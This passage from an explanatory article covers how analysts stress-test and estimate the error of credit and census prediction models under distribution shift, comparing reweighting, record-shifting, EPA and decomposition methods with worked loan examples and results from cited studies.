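People can also respond in ways that reweighting handles correctly. If the ten applicants pay off debts and become as reliable as everyone else in band 1, and the model judges them equally well, then 9% is correct. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) shows that the new loss is a reweighted version of the old one whenever people's changes don't alter the probability of each outcome given the inputs. But the weights then depend on the model, because applicants respond to its rules, so a lender comparing two models would need a different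 stressed population for each.

Those populations are hard to predict. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya with an app that imitated digital credit applications and rewarded people if it predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the exact rule tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but by widely varying amounts. Those who got only vague information often did not change in that direction. An analyst who assumes that every applicant responds perfectly will therefore get the wrong weights too.

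A model can also change the outcomes directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. According to the survey, the bank could solve this by predicting the risk at each interest rate, but changes in applicants' behaviour are harder to fix.

### The closest population and the one an event would produce

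Even without these problems, the closest population is not a forecast of any particular event. The second lender, who sorts applicants by debt and income, can show how much this matters.

Suppose this lender expects rising mortgage rates to increase the share of applicants with high debt from 40% to 60%. Half of its high-debt applicants have low incomes, and tilting on debt keeps that proportion. But higher mortgage rates mainly affect people who could afford a home, so assume that all of the newly indebted come from the group that had neither high debt nor low income.

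| Applicants | Error rate | Original share | Closest population | After the rise in mortgage rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5% | 40% | 26.7% | 20% |
| High debt only | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Low income only | 20% | 20% | 13.3% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | | 16% | 19% | 17% |

The tilt gives an increase of 3 points, three times the true increase. The tilted population has a KL divergence of 0.081 from the data, compared with 0.139 for the real one, so the real population is further from the data but less harmful.

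The analyst can improve the forecast by describing the event in more detail. Holding the share of low incomes at 40% lowers the forecast to 18.2%. If the analyst also holds the share of people with both problems at 20%, the forecast is exactly 17%. The three constraints then determine all four shares, so the rule of choosing the closest population has no effect. That rule is a reasonable default when the analyst knows only the new average, but any knowledge of what is causing the change should go into the constraints.

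### Moving records instead of reweighting them

Monteiro and Loubes, who change the records' values instead of their weights, look for the closest population in Wasserstein distance. To calculate this distance, imagine pairing each record in one population with a record in the other. The squared distance between the populations is

W² = the smallest possible average of (distance between paired records)²,

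where the minimum is over all possible pairings. More generally, the calculation can also split a record's weight among several partners. Moving 1% of applicants from a debt of 10,000 euros to an unseen value of 10,001 barely increases this distance, whereas it makes the KL divergence infinite.

If the stress is a new mean t for one variable whose old mean is m, the closest population has a simple form:

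new value = old value + (t − m).

Every record moves by the same amount. The average squared move equals the square of the average move plus the variance of the moves. The target fixes the average move, so the distance is smallest when the variance is zero. The other variables don't change, because moving them would add to the distance.

For the lender, raising the mean band to 1.158 means adding 0.458 to everyone's band, which gives bands of 0.458, 1.458 and 2.458 that don't exist. A continuous variable can also reach impossible values. In the census data, the lowest stress on the usual scale reduces the mean age from 38.5 to 19 by subtracting 19.5 years from everyone. People aged 19 or younger, at least 5% of the records, end up with negative ages.

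Monteiro and Loubes argue that keeping the distance small makes the stressed populations realistic. A constant shift leaves the correlations between variables unchanged, but it changes only one variable in each record. An unmarried student aged 20 can become an unmarried student aged 44, though few people of 44 have that student's record. Loubes co-wrote a 2018 paper that criticised tests of this kind for producing outliers.

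Four models were trained on 80% of the 48,842 records in Adult Income and stress-tested on the rest. High-income predictions peaked at an average age of about 50 and increased with education. Naive Bayes responded most to capital gains. Stressing age or education in either direction changed nearly 10% of the predictions.

Some of those changes may correct mistakes. If 10% of the loan model's decisions flipped and every applicant's true outcome stayed the same, the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 21%, depending on how many flips corrected a mistake. For Adult Income, it is doubtful that outcomes would stay the same, because someone with four more years of education might well earn more.

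Monteiro and Loubes also show that the choice of stress can make a model look fairer. Raising everyone's capital gains increased the share of women predicted to have a high income relative to the share of men, although the model was the same. They present this as a warning about "fairwashing", where someone picks data that hide a model's bias.

| | Reweighting | Moving records |
| --- | --- | --- |
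| Values outside the data | Impossible | Possible, including absurd ones |
| True outcomes | Known if the original file has them | Unknown without a further assumption |
| Decisions | Already on file | The analyst has to run the model again |
| Natural use | Different people apply | The same people's circumstances change |

The last row of the table can help an analyst choose between them. An advertising campaign aimed at indebted people changes who applies, which an analyst can represent by reweighting. A rise in interest rates increases the monthly payments of people who already have variable-rate loans. To forecast approvals after a rise, the lender could add the extra cost to each affected applicant's record and rerun the model. To forecast errors, it would also need to estimate how many of those applicants would default at the higher payment.

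## How reweighted estimates compare with real shifts

When analysts use weights to estimate a model's performance in a population it has already been applied to, they can compare the estimate with the true outcomes once they are known. They can't do this for a forecast of the model's performance in a recession if the recession never happens.

Suppose the lender has last year's applicants, whose outcomes it knows, and this month's application forms, whose outcomes it won't know for a year or more. It weights the old applicants so that their inputs resemble the new ones, and uses the weighted error rate as an estimate of how often the model is wrong now. If this month's debt bands hold 40%, 30% and 30% of applicants, the estimate is

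0.40 × 4% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.30 × 30% = 13.6%.

The arithmetic is the same as in a stress test, but the target comes from data instead of from the analyst. In a hypothetical stress test, the analyst picks an average and uses the smallest-divergence rule to set the rest, so the forecast can be wrong about both the mix of people and their outcomes. Here the new forms show the mix, which makes the task easier. If reweighting fails here, it is unlikely to do better in a hypothetical stress test.

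### Matching bins and predictions

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group designed Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA) for this task. It finds weights by exponential tilting, but with many targets at once, all measured in the new data. It sorts each input, and the model's predictions, into ten bins, then weights the old records so that every bin has the same share as in the new data.

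EPA uses bins because populations with the same mean can have different distributions. One of the paper's examples compares two populations with a mean of zero. The first is split evenly between the values −1 and +1, and the second between −2 and +2. Two models with cut-offs at 1.5 and 2.5 agree on everyone in the first population but disagree on half of the second. The loan data have the same problem, since a mean debt band of 1.158 is consistent with error rates from 13.2% to 19.1%.

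The paper also gives a condition under which matching is enough, which it calls alignment. Take any two models of the type under study and note, for each possible applicant, whether they disagree. Alignment holds if every such pattern of disagreement equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the matched quantities. Any two models then disagree equally often in the reweighted and the new population, and

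gap between estimated and true error ≤ minimum over models of { error in the reweighted population + error in the new population }.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if some single model does well in both populations. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the two populations are incompatible. The lender can't calculate the right-hand side without the new outcomes, and the right-hand side can be large even when nothing is wrong. If even the best model misclassifies 8% of applicants in each population, the guarantee allows a gap of 16 points.

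For decision trees, alignment would require matching the share of people in every region that any tree could mark out, and there are far too many regions to match. Binning each input separately is an approximation that can miss changes in combinations of inputs. When the correlation between debt and income rises at the second lender, so that 24% of applicants have both problems instead of 20%, the error rate rises from 16% to 16.6%, but the share of applicants in each debt or income bin stays the same. Matching the predictions would help if the model used the combination, but this lender's model uses only income.

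### How accurate EPA's estimates were

The team tested EPA on three kinds of shift. For the first, they split the Adult Income, home-equity credit and health survey datasets on one input at a time. They added a tenth of one part to the other to make the "old" data and used the remaining nine-tenths as the "new" data, which gave 292 shifts. For the second, they also resampled the outcomes so that 20% of the old records and 50% of the new ones were positive. The third used US census data from different states and years, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

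EPA was compared with four other ways of finding weights. SEES-C and SEES-D directly estimate how much more common each kind of record has become. A domain classifier learns to tell old records from new ones, and its predicted probabilities become weights. Kernel mean matching, in the version tested, matches only the mean of each input.

For some of the harmful shifts, the table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the model's true error. The true error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

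| Type of shift | True rise in error | EPA | SEES-C | SEES-D | Domain classifier | Kernel mean matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 0 to 11 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 15.8 |
| Inputs | 11 to 21 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 21 to 27 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 27 to 34 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Census | 24 to 34 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.7 | not run |

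The team reports 30–70% better error estimation than existing methods. That fits most rows, though SEES-C was slightly more accurate in the first. EPA was also faster, taking 4.6 seconds on average to find the weights, compared with 448 for SEES-C. A full evaluation took about a week per method, so the team did not repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

The first two rows are a favourable test because they involve covariate shifts, which reweighting is meant to handle. Splitting the data on an input leaves the probabilities of outcomes for given inputs unchanged. The results in the other rows are more surprising, because resampling the outcomes changes those probabilities too. Matching the predictions probably helps here. When high earners become more common, the model predicts high incomes more often, so EPA gives more weight to old records with such predictions,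 many of which belong to high earners.

This works only if the change in outcomes also shows up in the inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the outcome labels in a batch of test data without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell sharply, but a detector that used only the inputs raised no more alarms than it did without a shift. When the researchers instead changed how common each outcome was, the detector caught the shift at least 92% of the time on seven of ten datasets. EPA uses only inputs and predictions, so swapping the new records' labels would not change its weights or its estimate either.

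### When the records change but the people don't

Inputs can also shift because something has gone wrong with the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting in this situation, using data from a music streaming service and a model that predicts which subscribers will not renew. They measured the model's performance by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the subscribers who leave and raises few false alarms.

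One test changed customer behaviour by adding more users who listened little. Another simulated a failed join for a random half of the users, where the software can't match users to their listening records and enters zeros instead. Both changes lower the recorded activity, but only the first makes people more likely to leave. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 draws.

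| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exactly right when behaviour changed, but after the failed join it did worse than assuming that nothing had happened. In the old data, users with zero activity really had stopped listening, and many of them left. In the new data, many users recorded as having zero activity were still listening every day. Reweighting represented them by giving more weight to the old inactive users, and so greatly overestimated how many people were about to leave.

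The first lender could make the same mistake. Suppose a failed join records half of its applicants as having no debt, whatever they owe. The recorded shares of bands 0, 1 and 2 become 75%, 15% and 10%, and reweighting gives an error rate of 7.5%, down from 11%. But 25 of every 100 applicants are now in band 0 by mistake: 15 from band 1, where 43% of people default, and 10 from band 2, where 60% do. If the model approves all 25, it makes 12.5 wrong decisions on them, and the true error rate is 19%, which is closer to the lender's old estimate of 11% than to the reweighted one.

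Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that the recorded values changed and the people stayed the same, so it pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old outcomes. This assumption suits a failed join but not a real change in behaviour. Assuming no change gave better estimates when a failed join and a change in behaviour happened together than when either happened alone, probably because their effects on the F1 score partly cancelled out.

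### Reproducing the fault on the old records

The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose is to treat the two changes separately:

1. Use the logs of the data pipeline to find out what has broken. For example, a log may show which joins failed or how old a stored table is.
2. Reproduce the fault on the old records. If the join failed for half of the new users, erase the same values for a random half of the old ones, and fill the gaps as the live system does.
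3. Weight the old records to match the new ones, using only variables that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the altered old records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, using the weights.

In the loan example, the lender would set the recorded debts of half its old applicants to zero and run the model again, which would reveal the 19%. Unlike an ordinary reweighting test, this method requires access to the model.

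The third step has a drawback, because a broken variable can't contribute to the weights. If the activity data are out of date, the analyst can still match users' ages and countries, but the weights won't reflect a drop in listening among people of the same age and country.

The team tested the method with six kinds of simulated fault, including missing values, outdated tables and changed units. They used twelve tabular datasets from the TableShift benchmark and data on subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. These are the average errors, in hundredths, for faults that cause missing values.

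| Data and measure | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Fault and population together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TableShift, F1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Subscriptions, F1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Loans, F1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Loans, accuracy | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change was more accurate for the F1 score on loans. Plain reweighting did better here than in the failed-join test because the populations in these datasets actually differed. With outdated activity data, however, its average error for subscriptions was 17.0, compared with 11.4 for assuming no change and 8.5 for the combined method.

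These experiments assume that the analyst knows exactly which fault has occurred. In a further test with four faults at once, the team gave the method information about only some of them. Its error fell as the team specified more faults, and specifying one was enough to beat plain reweighting on every dataset and measure.

The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. The team followed the subscription model over twelve weeks with five faults, when outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, the method identified the best repair, which was to correct the currency units. Without the population weights, the same repair seemed slightly harmful.

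In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method missed the drop. The share of subscribers who left had almost doubled in a week, and performance would have fallen even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause. A conditional shift is one possibility, and neither the weights nor the pipeline logs would show it.

### Splitting a drop into its causes

Once some new outcomes are available, an analyst can work out how much of a drop in performance reweighting could have predicted. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a way to do this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The difficulty is that old and new error rates can be compared only for types of people who occur in both populations. They therefore construct a shared population, in which each type's share is proportional to

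p × q / (p + q),

where p is its share of the old population and q its share of the new one. A type that is rare in either is rare in the shared population too.

In the earlier example, band 2 doubles to 40% of applicants and its error rate rises from 30% to 45%. The shared population has 45% of applicants in band 0, 27% in band 1 and 28% in band 2. The analyst goes from the old error rate to the new one in three steps.

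| Mix of applicants | Error rates within bands | Overall error rate | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 11% | |
| Shared | Old | 12.9% | +1.9 |
| Shared | New | 17.1% | +4.2 |
| New | New | 21.75% | +4.65 |

The first change comes from having more of the difficult cases that were already common. The second is the conditional shift. The third comes from cases that are common now but were rare or absent before. With many inputs, the analyst can't list every type of person, so they train a classifier to tell the old file from the new one. They then weight each old record based on the probability that it came from the new file, and each new record based on the probability that it came from the old file.

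The conditional shift accounts for 39% of the rise in this example, but that figure depends on the population used for the comparison. The higher error rate in band 2 adds 3 points (28% of the rise) in the old mix and 6 points (56%) in the new mix. A reweighted forecast would underestimate the rise by those same 6 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the new mix, then searches for subgroups in which either kind of shift has reduced performance the most.

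The old and new data can't be compared across the full new mix of applicants if some of those applicants have no counterpart in the old data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of conditional shift then has no clear meaning, and proposes a definition that can be estimated without full overlap.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky demonstrate their method on a model that predicts whether people have a job. They trained it on census data from West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and applied it in Maryland, where it was 61% accurate. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a conditional shift, which arose because they had deliberately left education out of the data and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. Reweighting could represent this shift only if education was among the inputs. A new model trained in West Virginia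 with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

Validators of credit models are starting to use similar methods. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) concerns the KS statistic, which measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones. When the statistic falls too far, the framework first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the fall, then tests for a covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to the model. That last step looks risky given the failed-join experiment, because a fault in the data could also explain the remainder.

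### How often outcomes change too

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition to real differences between places and years. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census data and records of traffic accidents and taxi trips. They looked at 169 pairs of populations in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when it moved from one to the other. In 87% of the pairs, conditional shift caused more than half of the loss, and in 70% it caused more than 60%. (The paper's introduction puts the share "primarily attributed" to conditional shift at 80%, without explaining the difference.)

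These are the seven examples that they describe in most detail.

| Task | Shift | Loss of accuracy, in points | Due to conditional shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
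| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the shift in the last row by resampling Californians by age. Among the natural shifts, only the one over time came mainly from the inputs. A lender estimating the error rate for next year's applicants in the same region faces a shift more like that one than like a move to Puerto Rico. But the shift over time is only one example, from years without a sudden economic shock.

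The percentages cover only large losses of accuracy, so they don't show how common conditional shift is when accuracy falls only slightly. They also depend on the choice of shared population, as in the loan example. Even so, most of these large losses would have surprised an analyst who relied on reweighting alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that missing variables are the main cause. In one experiment that supports this, adding a census variable on how well people speak English reduced the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. They also found that outcomes differed most between the two places for college graduates in business and education jobs. A lender in a similar position would know from such a finding whose outcomes to collect first.

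A second benchmark gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that models lose more performance when the overall share of positive outcomes changes more, but a covariate shift can change that share too.

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) used data from one US state to estimate the share of people in another who earn more than $50,000. Existing estimators made large errors for some states, including Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. A new estimator, which also allows for random differences between states, did much better, especially when the two states had very different populations. The test estimated an average outcome rather than a model's error rate, but a lender would face the same difficulty in applying its existing records to a new state.

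### Checking a stress test against real data

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template for checking stress tests, although it tests generated images rather than reweighted data. The researchers use a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if a different type of scanner had taken it, and measure how much worse a classifier does on the new images. They then run the same classifier on real images from that scanner, selected so that the share of patients with the disease matches the original test set. For chest X-rays, they also match the mix of ages. Without this matching, a difference between the patients could look like an effect of the scanner.

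The team did this for models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and models that rate breast density in mammograms. For comparison, they also tried simple image edits, such as changing brightness or sharpness.

| Change | Correlation with real change, generated images | Correlation, best simple edit | Generated images got the direction right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner, chest | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
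| Recorded sex, chest | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted changes are the right size, so the team also measured the average error. For one mammography scanner, the generated images underestimated the drop in performance, with an average error of 0.031 on the AUROC scale, hardly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple edits. For another scanner, the error was only 0.003. Stammel and colleagues don't report significance tests because many of the classifiers share the same design and test images, so their results are not independent. The generative model's training data included images from the target scanners. Like reweighting, the model could not have predicted the effect of a scanner that was missing from its data.

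A lender could check reweighting the same way on its own history. For each past year, it could weight the previous year's records to match the new applicants, estimate the error rate, and compare that with the rate it later observed. It should record whether the estimate moved in the right direction, how far off it was, and whether it was closer than a guess of no change. To test the method as it would be used in a hypothetical stress scenario, the lender could repeat the exercise using only the new year's average debt as the target. By comparing the accuracy of the two sets of estimates, it could see how much accuracy it loses when the smallest-divergence rule determines the rest of the distribution.
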